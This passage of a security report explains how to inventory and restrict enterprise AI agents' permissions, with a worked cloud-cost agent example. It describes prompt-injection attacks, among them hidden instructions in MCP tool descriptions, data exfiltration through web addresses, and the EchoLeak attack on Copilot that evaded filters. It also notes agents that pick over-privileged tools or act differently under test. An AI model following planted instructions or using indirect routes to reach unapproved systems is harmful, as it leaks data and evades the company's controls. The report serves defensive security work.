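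An agent can also write something that runs later. FINOS lists scheduled tasks, service definitions and build system configurations among the places it can do this. The company should count these as connections even if the agent has stopped by the time they take effect.

### How AgenTRIM reconstructs an agent's tools

Software can do part of the listing. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Fujitsu that reconstructs the list of an agent's tools before deployment and tests whether each one exists. The system also filters the tools while the agent works, but a company could use just the reconstruction, which has five stages.

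1. AgenTRIM starts from the agent's main script and follows every local file that the script imports. It looks for the ways in which programmers usually declare a tool, such as an "@tool" marker above a function, and follows configuration files that point to MCP servers. If the code is missing or incomplete, it asks the agent to list its own tools.
2. A language model writes a request designed to trigger each candidate tool. The agent carries out the request in a controlled environment, and a log shows which tools it called, with what inputs and outputs. AgenTRIM keeps only the tools that appear in the log.
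3. A language model rewrites each tool's description from the logged behaviour, so that the description no longer depends on the supplier's text.
4. The model proposes other tools that would fit with those already found, and AgenTRIM tests them in the same way.
5. A model labels each tool as high or low risk. By default, tools that make lasting changes are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk.

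Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on 500 agent configurations, each with a random selection from a pool of 20 tools. It found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that weren't there. It also found every tool in six agents or sets of tasks that other developers had built.

Without the testing stage, Betser and colleagues' code analysis listed about 3.5 nonexistent tools for every real one and missed a tenth of the real ones. When they kept the testing but replaced the code analysis with the agent's own account of its tools, they found 94% of the real ones. Asking the agent and testing its answers is therefore a reasonable but incomplete fallback when there is no code to analyse.

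These results apply when the code is complete. To simulate outdated code, Betser and colleagues gave agents all 20 tools, then deleted some from the list the code analysis had produced. The search stage recovered only a small share of the deleted tools.

| Tools deleted, out of 20 | Share of all tools found without the search | Share found with the search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 5 | 75% | 80% |
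| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 15 | 25% | 35% |

The share of tools that AgenTRIM found rose to between 94% and 98% when it received a list of tools to check. But that list contained all 20 tools, so AgenTRIM only had to test names it already had. The experiment suggests that confirming a suspected tool is much easier than discovering an unsuspected one. A company can therefore include every tool that a colleague remembers or an old configuration file mentions in its list of candidates, because testing will remove those that don't exist.

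The pool of 20 contained web search, database, email and mathematical tools but no command line, and one test request would show very little of what a command line can do. The tests also run the tools, so testing a deletion tool will probably delete something. Betser and colleagues recommend using an isolated environment.

AgenTRIM covers only the agent's tools. It might show that the cloud-cost agent can write to source control, but it isn't designed to trace the effects of those writes on other systems.

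### Following each connection until nothing new appears

To find what the agent can reach beyond its tools, the company can draw the inventory as a directed graph, with systems as points joined by arrows. An arrow from one system to another means that the agent could use its present access to the first to trigger, change or read the second. The agent's reachable access is every system it can get to by following arrows from its starting points.

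Suppose the company has extended the cloud-cost agent's access, and the approval form now lists four systems: billing data (including the monitoring logs), source control, chat and a code sandbox. Source control is where the company keeps its programs and their history. The sandbox is a separate environment where the agent can run its own code.

Whenever somebody writes to source control, a build pipeline automatically tests and installs the new code. The pipeline can change the production account, where the company's live services run, and the production account can read the customer database. The sandbox can reach the internet.

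If S is the set of starting points and R is the set of systems reached so far, the procedure is:

- Start with R = S.
- Add to R every system at the end of an arrow that begins in R.
- Repeat until a round adds nothing.

Because the number of systems is finite, the procedure always ends. In the example it takes four rounds.

| Round | New systems | How the agent reaches them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
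| Start | Billing data, source control, chat, code sandbox | Listed on the approval form | 4 |
| 1 | Build pipeline, internet | Writing to source control; connecting from the sandbox | 6 |
| 2 | Production account | Through the build pipeline | 7 |
| 3 | Customer database | Through the production account | 8 |
| 4 | None | | 8 |

The manager who signed the form approved access to four systems, but the agent can reach eight, including the customer database. Nobody made an obvious mistake, since the pipeline has to change the production account to install new code, and the company's services need customer data. But the agent could reach that data by adding a few lines to a program and letting the pipeline install it.

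The agent may be able to reach the database without seeing the customer records itself. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom, and another of where information came from and where it can flow. In the example, authority flows from the agent to the database, but the records come back only if there is a return route, such as a build log the agent can read. A company worried about leaks needs to trace both. The database belongs in the count even if the agent can't see the records, because a program the agent wrote could send them elsewhere.

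Suppose the company makes the agent's access to source control read-only. The agent can no longer start the pipeline, so it can't reach the pipeline, the production account or the customer database, which leaves five systems. The company should record permissions as (action, system) pairs because the arrow to the pipeline starts from (write, source control). A graph with a single point for source control would list the same systems before and after the change.

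The reduction from eight to five assumes that the repositories hold no usable credentials. If a developer once saved a key to the production account in a repository, the agent can read the key and use it from the sandbox over the internet. The production account and the customer database then become reachable again, bringing the total to seven. Because this route needs both the key and the network connection, a single arrow can't represent it. The company can instead write it as a rule with two conditions and add the production account to R only when both are met. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

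FINOS also suggests preventing the agent from writing to build files and the pipeline's configuration. In the example, the agent could then no longer change the pipeline's instructions, but the pipeline would still install other code that the agent had changed. The arrow would therefore remain unless a person had to approve those changes first.

In a large company, so many systems are connected that the procedure may list nearly all of them as reachable by the agent. That list may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. It is more useful to know which connections matter most, which the company can find out by removing one arrow at a time and repeating the calculation.

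| Arrow removed | Systems that drop out |
|---|---|
| Source control to build pipeline | 3 |
| Build pipeline to production account | 2 |
| Production account to customer database | 1 |
| Code sandbox to internet | 1 |

When the company is unsure whether a connection exists, it is safer to draw the arrow. Including a connection that doesn't exist overestimates the agent's reach and may waste some time, but if the company leaves out a real one, it may also miss every system behind it.

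### Marking what the agent could do

The company should mark each entry in the inventory as read, write, irreversible or external, because a simple count of systems gives reading a price list the same weight as deleting a customer database. An action is irreversible if the company could not undo it at reasonable cost, and external if it can send data or have an effect outside the company.

An entry can have more than one mark. Paying a supplier is a write that is irreversible and external. Changing a file in source control is a write but usually reversible, because the system keeps the old version. Posting a message in the team's chat is a write that may be irreversible in practice, because colleagues will have read it before anyone deletes it.

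Published schemes usually give each tool a single level instead. *SafeHarness* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, has five levels in ascending order of risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. A single level suits software that has to enforce a maximum level, but it loses information about a tool that belongs in two categories, such as one that deletes files on another company's server.

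AgenTRIM's default division of tools into high and low risk can miss a tool's ability to send data outside the company. Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The attack that most often got through asked the agent to visit a website, and it succeeded about half the time. AgenTRIM had labelled the tool low-risk because visiting a website counts as reading, but the web address itself can carry company data to an outside site. A scheme with separate marks for reading and external access would have given the tool both.

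Betser and colleagues accept that reading confidential data, such as medical records, can be a high-risk action, and they suggest that organisations set their own labels. For the cloud-cost agent, the company might note how sensitive the data is in every entry marked "read".

### Recording what remains unknown

Some questions will still be unanswered when the company wants to deploy the agent. A supplier may not reply, or the engineer who built an old connection may have left. The company should record these gaps in the inventory, with the name of the person trying to close them, because a blank space could mean either that there is no connection or that nobody has looked.

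An organisation can calculate an agent's reach twice, once with only confirmed connections and once with every unresolved connection included. Suppose a company has made its agent's access to source control read-only but hasn't yet searched the repositories for keys. Five systems are confirmed as reachable, and the total rises to seven if the repositories contain a key to the production account. One of the two extra systems is the customer database, so the company should search the repositories before it deploys the agent. If the only unconfirmed system held nothing sensitive, such as the canteen menu, the company could reasonably deploy the agent without searching first.

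### What an inventory record should contain

The record below is for one permission of the cloud-cost agent, before the company makes its access read-only. The details are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | Cloud-cost agent; finds out why cloud spending rose and proposes cuts |
| Owner | Maria Lind, head of cloud operations |
| Who can give it tasks | Six people in finance and cloud operations |
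| Permission | (write, source control) |
| Credential | Token for the agent's own service account; expires on 31 December |
| What the issuer reports | Read and write in all 140 repositories; no right to change access settings |
| Tool or route | Source-control connector; command line in the sandbox |
| Direct connections | Build pipeline, which starts after every write |
| Further reach | Production account, customer database |
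| Marks | Write |
| Reason for the permission | The agent proposes cuts by editing configuration files |
| Unknown | Whether any repository holds a usable credential |
| Last checked | 5 October 2026, from the token settings and the pipeline's configuration |

The marks describe the permission's direct effect. The production account and the customer database have their own entries, and the company might mark changes to the production account as irreversible.

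Even one record can help the company question whether the agent needs all its access. The agent has write access to 140 repositories so that it can propose cuts, but it could propose them in chat, which it can already use. The company might then decide that the agent needs only read access to source control.

Published schemes cover some of these fields. Katmor recommends listing each agent's owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority and behaviour while running. Okta recommends a central registry with four fields. FINOS recommends a matrix of the APIs and data sources that each type of agent can use, with a business justification for every permission.

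| Information | Katmor, in Help Net Security | Okta's registry | FINOS's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purpose or justification | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each permission |
| What the agent can use | Tools | Scope of data access | Interfaces, endpoints and data sources |
| Credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Indirect reach | Partly, as effective authority | No | No |
| Observed behaviour | Yes | No | No |
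| History | No | Creation date | Version control |

Okta and FINOS both recommend monitoring agents' behaviour, but separately from the registry or matrix. Katmor's "effective authority" is the closest idea to reachable access. He uses it to describe accounts whose permissions have grown well beyond the agent's original job. It covers what a credential permits, but not necessarily what other systems will do in response. A company might discover an indirect route by comparing the agent's approved purpose with its observed behaviour, but that happens after the agent has used the route, whereas the graph can reveal it beforehand.

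FINOS's matrix is poorly suited to open-ended agents because it sets permissions by type of agent. Its examples, such as customer service and trading agents, mostly resemble human jobs. Two agents of the same type can reach very different systems if one runs on a machine with a forgotten key. The matrix is still a good record of what the organisation meant to allow, and FINOS's requirement to justify each permission and keep old versions is worth copying.

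### What the list will miss

Even a careful inventory can be wrong about what a tool does. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, points out that the way an MCP tool works may be hidden from the application that uses it, which makes the risks difficult to map. The company may have only the supplier's description to rely on, and that description can be part of an attack. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes malicious servers whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the developer had written them.

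Testing doesn't fully solve this problem. Betser and colleagues built malicious tools that copied a prohibited system file. AgenTRIM's rewritten description of one, a weather tool, mentions only that it retrieves weather information for a given location. The log recorded the tool's inputs and outputs, but not the copying that happened in between. The experiment was testing whether a plain description would stop agents from favouring the malicious tool, and the new description largely did. But a company that relied on that description for its inventory would not learn that the tool accesses the file. It would need to read the tool's code, or monitor which files and network addresses the tool uses when it runs.

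A tool can also change after the company has listed it, so an inventory goes out of date unless somebody keeps checking it. SafeHarness addresses part of this by computing a signature from each tool's description at registration and checking it again before the agent may use the tool. If somebody has since added an instruction to the description to copy every email to an outside address, the signatures won't match and the system blocks the call. But if the supplier changes the program behind the tool without changing the description, the signature will still match. Inside the company, an engineer who gives the build pipeline access to another database extends the reach of every agent that can start the pipeline, probably without knowing that those agents exist.

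The agent may also find credentials while it works. People leave keys in configuration files, wiki pages, support tickets and chat messages, some of which the cloud-cost agent reads during its investigations. Keys that everyone has forgotten will be missing from the organisation's list. Scanning software can search the repositories and chat history for text that looks like a key, and the company can cancel any keys it finds before the agent reads them. But an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence is hard for a scanner to recognise, though a language model may recognise it easily.

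## What limits can be set before the agent's tasks are known?

The company knows from the inventory what the cloud-cost agent can reach, but it must still decide how much of that access to keep without knowing what people will ask the agent to investigate next. It can start by setting an outer limit on the access that anyone may ever grant the agent, whatever its task. The company can base this limit on the harm each action could do, so it doesn't need to predict the agent's work.

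### Starting from harm instead of a job

A manager reviews the invoice agent's permissions by checking whether its job requires them. For the cloud-cost agent, the company can ask what would happen if the agent used a permission wrongly, as fast as the system allowed, before anybody noticed. Losing the backups would be equally bad whether the agent had misread a storage bill or followed an instruction an attacker had planted in a log.

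OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security teams, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary. In one of the guide's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. The approval stops a bad reply, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, which could leak by another route. The company therefore has to rate reading and sending separately.

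The Five Eyes guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It comes from six security agencies in the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), and the Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026. Likelihood is the hardest of the three to judge for an open-ended agent. Nobody knows how likely the cloud-cost agent is to delete a backup, and the answer may change with the next task or model version. Impact and reversibility depend mostly on the company's own systems, so it makes sense to use those two to set the outer limit.

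The result might look like this for the cloud-cost agent. The entries are illustrative.

| (Action, system) | Worst plausible result | Can the company undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (read, billing data) | Staff outside finance learn what projects cost | No, but the harm is small | Available from the start |
| (read, storage settings) | An attacker learns how the company stores its data | No | Available when a task needs it |
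| (stop, test machine) | A team loses a morning's work | Mostly | Available when a task needs it, up to 20 machines a day |
| (write, source control) | Faulty code reaches customers | Yes, after an outage | Only if a person approves each change before the pipeline runs |
| (delete, backups) | The company loses data permanently | No | Never |
| (read, payroll system) | Salaries leak | No | Never |
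| (change policy, access system) | The agent gives itself any other permission | Only in part | Never |

The agent may well find that old backups are the reason for the higher bill. It can then propose deleting them, and an employee with the right permission can do it. This takes a little time, but the company no longer has to foresee every way the agent could delete the wrong backups.

An exclusion only works if software outside the model enforces it. The company should give the agent no credential for the payroll system, block the network route, and then recalculate which systems the agent can reach. If payroll is still among them, the exclusion isn't being enforced. Telling the agent to keep out isn't enough. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing an organisation's policies into an agent's prompt did not reliably prevent violations. Adding a separate guard,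 trained to check each tool call, cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44% compared with the prompt alone, which left more than half of the original rate.

The company also needs a rule for systems that it hasn't rated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deny lists of what an agent may not do and allow lists of the tools it may use. A deny list by itself goes out of date whenever somebody installs a new system, so it is safer to refuse access to any system until someone has rated it. With an open-ended agent, this will block some legitimate work. The company should count those refusals, since Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge such controls by false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

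### Read-only access, caps and separate environments

Read-only access is a sensible default for an agent that gathers information, but the agent can still leak data, and a company can't take leaked data back. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends separate boundaries for reading, writing, exporting and administering. Exporting deserves its own boundary because an agent that looks up one customer's bill rarely needs to download the whole customer list. Since an update can add a write action to a read-only tool, OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

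A cap on volume or spending limits how much the agent can do before somebody steps in. Suppose the cloud-cost agent may run test machines costing up to $200 an hour, and it reaches that limit by mistake on a Friday evening. If nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the company has lost $12,000. A second cap of $1,000 per task would have stopped the agent after five hours. Caps must also apply to the combined total of everything the agent starts. If it starts ten sub-agents and each may stop 20 machines a day, together they can stop 200 a day.

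Caps don't help when the first action does the damage, or when the agent spends an acceptable amount for the wrong purpose. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

The company could prevent that particular payment by requiring an approved purchase order for each one. This is a limit on a tool's arguments, the details that the agent fills in when it calls the tool, such as a recipient or an amount. Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which to apply least privilege:

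- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step requires the tool
- which arguments the agent may use
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- what authority a sub-agent receives

The company can set four of these in advance, but it can't know whether a step requires a tool until the task is under way. In the test set that Shang and colleagues built, every violation used a tool the agent was permitted to use, so a list of approved tools would have stopped none of them. Because they designed the set that way, it doesn't show how common such violations are in practice.

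A separate environment lets the agent try changes on a copy of a system. If the copy includes customer data, the agent can leak it as easily as from the original, but without that data the agent can't discover that one customer's enormous files caused the higher bill. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping high-risk agents apart from one another and giving agents no write access to logs, so that an agent can't alter the record of its own actions.

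### Forbidden combinations

Some permissions are acceptable alone but dangerous together, like initiating a payment and authorising it. A forbidden combination is a set of such permissions that the company doesn't let any one agent hold.

The best-known example for AI agents comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). An agent can be made to leak private data if it can read that data, take in text that an attacker could have written, and send information outside. An attacker needs all three because the text carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is the target, and the outside connection delivers it.

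The cloud-cost agent already has this combination, although nobody planned it. It reads billing data and source code. The monitoring logs can contain text from outsiders, such as what a visitor typed into a form on the company's website, and the agent's sandbox can reach the internet. Willison argues that MCP makes such accidents likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. His example is an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server could read private code, read issues that anyone can post, and publish changes.

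Like Christodorescu and colleagues, Willison doesn't trust filters that catch most but not all planted instructions. He advises people who choose their own mix of tools to avoid the combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

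- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes the state of a system or communicates externally

If a task requires all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes inside the company. An agent that reads text from outsiders and can delete customer records breaks Meta's rule even if it cannot send anything out.

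Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require a person to check messages before it sends them to anyone new. An agent can also change properties partway through a session. The cloud-cost agent could look up cloud prices on the internet, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. This stops working if the agent starts a new session with its connection restored and its memory intact, because that memory could still contain the private data or an instruction it picked up on the web.

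Meta supports the rule with reasoning and hypothetical cases rather than test results, and acknowledges that some uses people want don't fit it, such as background work where human approval is disruptive. The rule also isn't meant to prevent ordinary mistakes. The internal coding agent in Meta's example reads only trusted text, but it can change production systems and could break them without any attacker, so a company that follows the rule still needs its harm-based limits.

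### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated the three-part combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that an attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions hidden in it. Its answer then carried internal data out of the company without the employee clicking on anything. The Spanish national cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), rates it as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

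Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on 11 June. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions and restrictions on outside links, but Aim Labs got past both.

Reddy and Gujral point out that in EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The data left through the program that displayed Copilot's answers, which automatically loaded content from the web. Copilot had been granted access to email and files, but it could reach this route out without being granted it. So Okta is not quite right to cite EchoLeak as a case in which every action was authorised and only the combination was catastrophic. Someone checking a list of Copilot's permissions for the forbidden combination would have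 found only two of its three parts, because the route out wasn't on the list.

A company should therefore look for forbidden combinations in an agent's reachable access. Even after the company cuts the cloud-cost agent's sandbox off from the internet, the agent may still be able to send data out by posting in chat, because many chat programs automatically fetch a preview of any web address that someone posts.

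The customer can't always remove one of the parts. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Before the fix, a customer's only sure protection would have been to keep Copilot away from confidential material.

### Checking combinations without reviewing each one

Twelve tools form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2) and 220 sets of three (12 × 11 × 10 / 6). Reviewing all 286 combinations at five minutes each would take almost 24 hours, and a thirteenth tool would add 78 more combinations. Thirty tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

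It is quicker to label the tools and write rules about the labels. Someone records whether each of the 12 tools can read private data, whether it can bring in text from outsiders, and whether it can send anything out. Software can then use those 36 answers to check whether an agent's tools together have all three labels. The inventory already marks external effects and has notes on sensitive data, so it only needs one more mark, for untrusted text. A review of pairs could also miss a single tool that does all three, such as the GitHub server, but its labels would show the problem.

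Labels won't reveal a danger nobody has thought of, so the company needs more than one rule. OpenAI identifies another dangerous combination, a command line with unrestricted internet access, which can bypass other controls. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two dangers that reviewers miss when they check permissions one at a time. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it, or it may influence other agents that can do what it cannot. If the cloud-cost agent can give tasks to one that emails customers, the company should check both agents' permissions together.

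### Inferring permissions from a trial

The company could also let the agent work for a while, log the permissions it uses, and grant those. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a product that does this for accounts in Amazon's cloud. The product reads up to 90 days of logs and drafts a policy from the recorded activity, which an administrator reviews and narrows to particular resources. The draft omits some permissions, such as those for individual actions on stored data and for passing a role to another service, which can considerably extend what an account can reach. The product also reads log entries for refused requests, so the administrator should check that the draft doesn't include anything the agent tried but wasn't allowed to do.

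A trial can also miss permissions that the agent rarely needs. Suppose 2% of tasks need a certain permission and tasks are independent of each other. The probability that none of 50 trial tasks needs it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For 150 tasks, it is about 5%.

| Share of tasks that need the permission | Chance of missing it in 50 tasks | In 150 tasks | In 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
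| 2% | 36% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, if a share p of tasks needs a permission, a trial must include about 3/p tasks to reduce the chance of missing that permission to 5%. Missing one permission may not matter much, but an agent can have many rare needs. If there are 20 permissions that 2% of tasks each require, a trial of 50 tasks will miss about seven of them on average. If those needs are independent, roughly one later task in eight will require at least one of the seven.

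The real figures are probably worse because tasks come in clusters. Fifty investigations in one month might concern only ten problems, and every investigation of the same problem might need the same permissions. The trial would then amount to ten independent tasks, and the chance of missing a permission that 2% of tasks need would rise to 82% (0.98^10).

The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the trial. This is reasonable for the invoice agent, since next year's invoices will look much like this year's. But the cloud-cost agent's next investigation may lead to a system the company hasn't bought yet. The 2% then isn't well defined, and a longer trial of old problems won't fix that.

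The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it chooses to do the task, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Two plans may both succeed while one exposes far more data, and a trial records only the permissions for the plan the agent chose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. A list of permissions based on a trial can therefore include some the agent doesn't need, as well as omit some it does.

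*AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns access policies for agents from samples of their normal behaviour. Its developers tested it on two applications, with 80 harmless scenarios and 20 that broke the policy, and report few false refusals. Half of these involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved harmless work that departed from the sampled workflows. The developers conclude that they need a broader set of samples, but it is hard to know when the set is broad enough for an open-ended agent.

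*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) notes that logs can be incomplete for ordinary software too, because they miss parts of a program that nobody has triggered. With ordinary software, though, an analyst can find those parts by reading the code. A trial is still a good way to choose an agent's starting permissions within the outer limit, but it shouldn't determine the limit itself.

### Expanding access in stages

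If the agent does well, people will want it to do more. Microsoft describes a drift similar to Dern's example, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than it intended. An outer limit won't stop people from asking for more, but somebody will have to make and defend a separate decision to exceed it.

OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate", a check that an organisation completes before extending an agent's reach. The organisation should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It should also confirm that monitoring and recovery would still work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that organisations should withdraw some of an agent's access after failures.

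A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent completes 50 independent tasks without an incident, its true incident rate could still be almost 6%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 50 tasks cleanly. The record also covers only the permissions the agent had. If the agent has spent three months reading billing data, the company has learned little about what it will do once it can stop machines, and nothing about how it responds to an attack unless someone attacked it. Before granting the new permission, the company should test it in a separate environment, including tests with planted instructions that simulate an attack.

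*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that one set of permissions large enough for every task will often exceed what any particular task requires. Even a well-chosen outer limit therefore works best as a ceiling on the permissions that the company issues for each task.

### How much should an agent be allowed to do?

In the introduction to their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both profit when customers use agents more widely, don't exclude any kind of work. OpenAI recommends stronger controls as the potential impact increases, while Microsoft recommends giving the agent a minimal basic role and adding to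 it temporarily.

The rest of the Five Eyes guidance is less strict than its introduction. The sections on deployment and operation recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, requiring human approval before high-impact actions such as deleting critical records, and using short-lived credentials for privileged work. Organisations would hardly need these measures for agents that did only low-risk tasks. Appendix A lists prerequisites, including permissions that specify exact resources, operations and periods. It also advises organisations to use only components whose possible effects the owner fully understands and accepts, which is hard to do for an agent that can start a build pipeline.

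In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This suggests that the word "only" in the introduction seems to apply for now rather than permanently, which would reconcile the two passages, but the agencies don't explain how to tell when it stops applying. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), speaking only for itself, encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses of agents before expanding their privileges, which is closer to the suppliers' position.

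The practical recommendations overlap considerably.

| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | No kind excluded | No kind excluded |
| Combined permissions | Separate agents for different functions | Test capabilities together | Analyse all of an agent's permissions together |
| High-impact actions | Human approval | Independent check | Additional approval |
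| Before expanding | Continuous evaluation | Failure scenarios, approval, monitoring and recovery | Narrow roles, approved tools and audit logs |

The best argument for the agencies' caution is that nobody can yet reliably check an agent's behaviour in advance. The agencies warn that evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. A company that can't measure how likely an agent is to fail can still limit how much it would lose if the agent did, which is a reason for caution even if agents rarely fail.

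OpenAI's best argument is that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards less governed tools. A strict company might then have agents it doesn't know about, running with employees' full permissions. Okta goes further and calls an agent restricted to one system "safe but useless", citing the popularity of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people connect to their messages, email and browser. Okta also ran 10,000 simulated attacks to illustrate the trade-off between usefulness and exposure, but it sells authorisation software and designed the simulations itself. OpenClaw's popularity shows that people want agents with broad access, but it doesn't show that they turned to it because their employers were strict. OpenAI gives no figures for how often strict controls push employees to other tools.

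Which argument is stronger depends on the permission. The agencies have the better case on deleting backups, because a single mistake could be permanent and few employees would turn to an unapproved agent just because the approved one can't delete them. The company has less to lose with billing data, and a finance analyst whose agent can't read the bills might well paste them into a personal chatbot.

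The limits also affect whether a task is low-risk. "Find out why spending rose" is not a clearly defined task, so the agencies' guidance, read literally, would rule it out as a first task. But if the agent can only read billing data and post in one internal chat channel, with link previews switched off, it can do little damage however it interprets the instruction. If it can also write to source control and start the build pipeline, the same instruction could lead it to bring down the company's live services.

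## Can access be narrowed for each task while the agent works?

An outer limit caps the access that the cloud-cost agent may ever hold, but most tasks need much less. With task-scoped access, the company can issue permissions for one task and withdraw them when the task ends. Organisations gave up on this for employees because somebody had to work out what access each task needed. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can try to work this out instead.

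### One task from request to expiry

Suppose Maria Lind, who owns the cloud-cost agent, asks it to list all customer database backups made before June and post their total size in the team's chat.

1. The company's software records the task, gives it an identifier and notes who asked for it.
2. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, proposes the permissions the task needs. It proposes (read, storage settings) and (post, team chat). Because the request mentions old backups, it also proposes (delete, backups).
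3. The software removes any permission outside the outer limit, including (delete, backups). If P is the proposed set and L is the outer limit, the agent gets P ∩ L, the permissions that are in both.
4. A credential service issues a credential for the two remaining permissions. The credential names the task and expires after 20 minutes.
5. Before each call runs, software outside the model checks that the credential is still valid and covers the action, the system and, ideally, the arguments.
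6. The service cancels the credential when the task ends, or after 20 minutes if the agent is still working.

The outer limit corrects only some of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier had proposed (stop, test machine), which the company allows for tasks that require it, the agent would have received a permission it didn't need for this task.

The check before each call follows the old principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access when it happens. Surapani and colleagues build their review around this moment because a check at the start of a task can't account for what the agent later tries to do.

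Access is hard to withdraw completely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that services may keep copies of a token for a while and that requests already under way will finish. The agent's memory may also still contain what it read.

### What the OAuth extensions add

With ordinary OAuth, the credential in this example might carry the scope "storage.read", which covers every project's storage. Rich Authorization Requests would let the company specify only the customer database's backups. If the storage service had to call another service to find the sizes of the backups, a Transaction Token would let the second service check the original authorisation too.

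Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that Rich Authorization Requests can't specify an amount that depends on a value nobody has looked up yet. A request can specify a payment of $100 to Bob, but not "a quarter of my Citi balance" before the balance is known. If the agent asks for a new authorisation whenever it learns such a value, the user has to confirm every step.

### Predicting permissions from the task description

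*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests one way to choose a task's permissions in advance. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A role ceiling lists every permission an agent working for a given department may hold. A classifier then reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Fixed rules then remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, unless company policy lets that department do both.

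The data in Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* are almost entirely synthetic. They consist of 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments, and a language model labelled each task with the permissions it needed. Noyan reports that people reviewed 60 of the 600 records. Agreement on the labels was 0.967, where 1 is perfect, but only after the reviewers had resolved their disagreements. Noyan also revised the company's policy and the tasks together, which reduced conflicts with the role ceilings from 46 to three. Tasks in a real company would probably fit its roles less neatly.

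Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run itself, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The two baselines were a method that used only word frequencies and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose Anthropic model given six examples and no further training. No agent carried out any of the tasks.

| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
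| Tasks given an unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average risk score of unnecessary permissions | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

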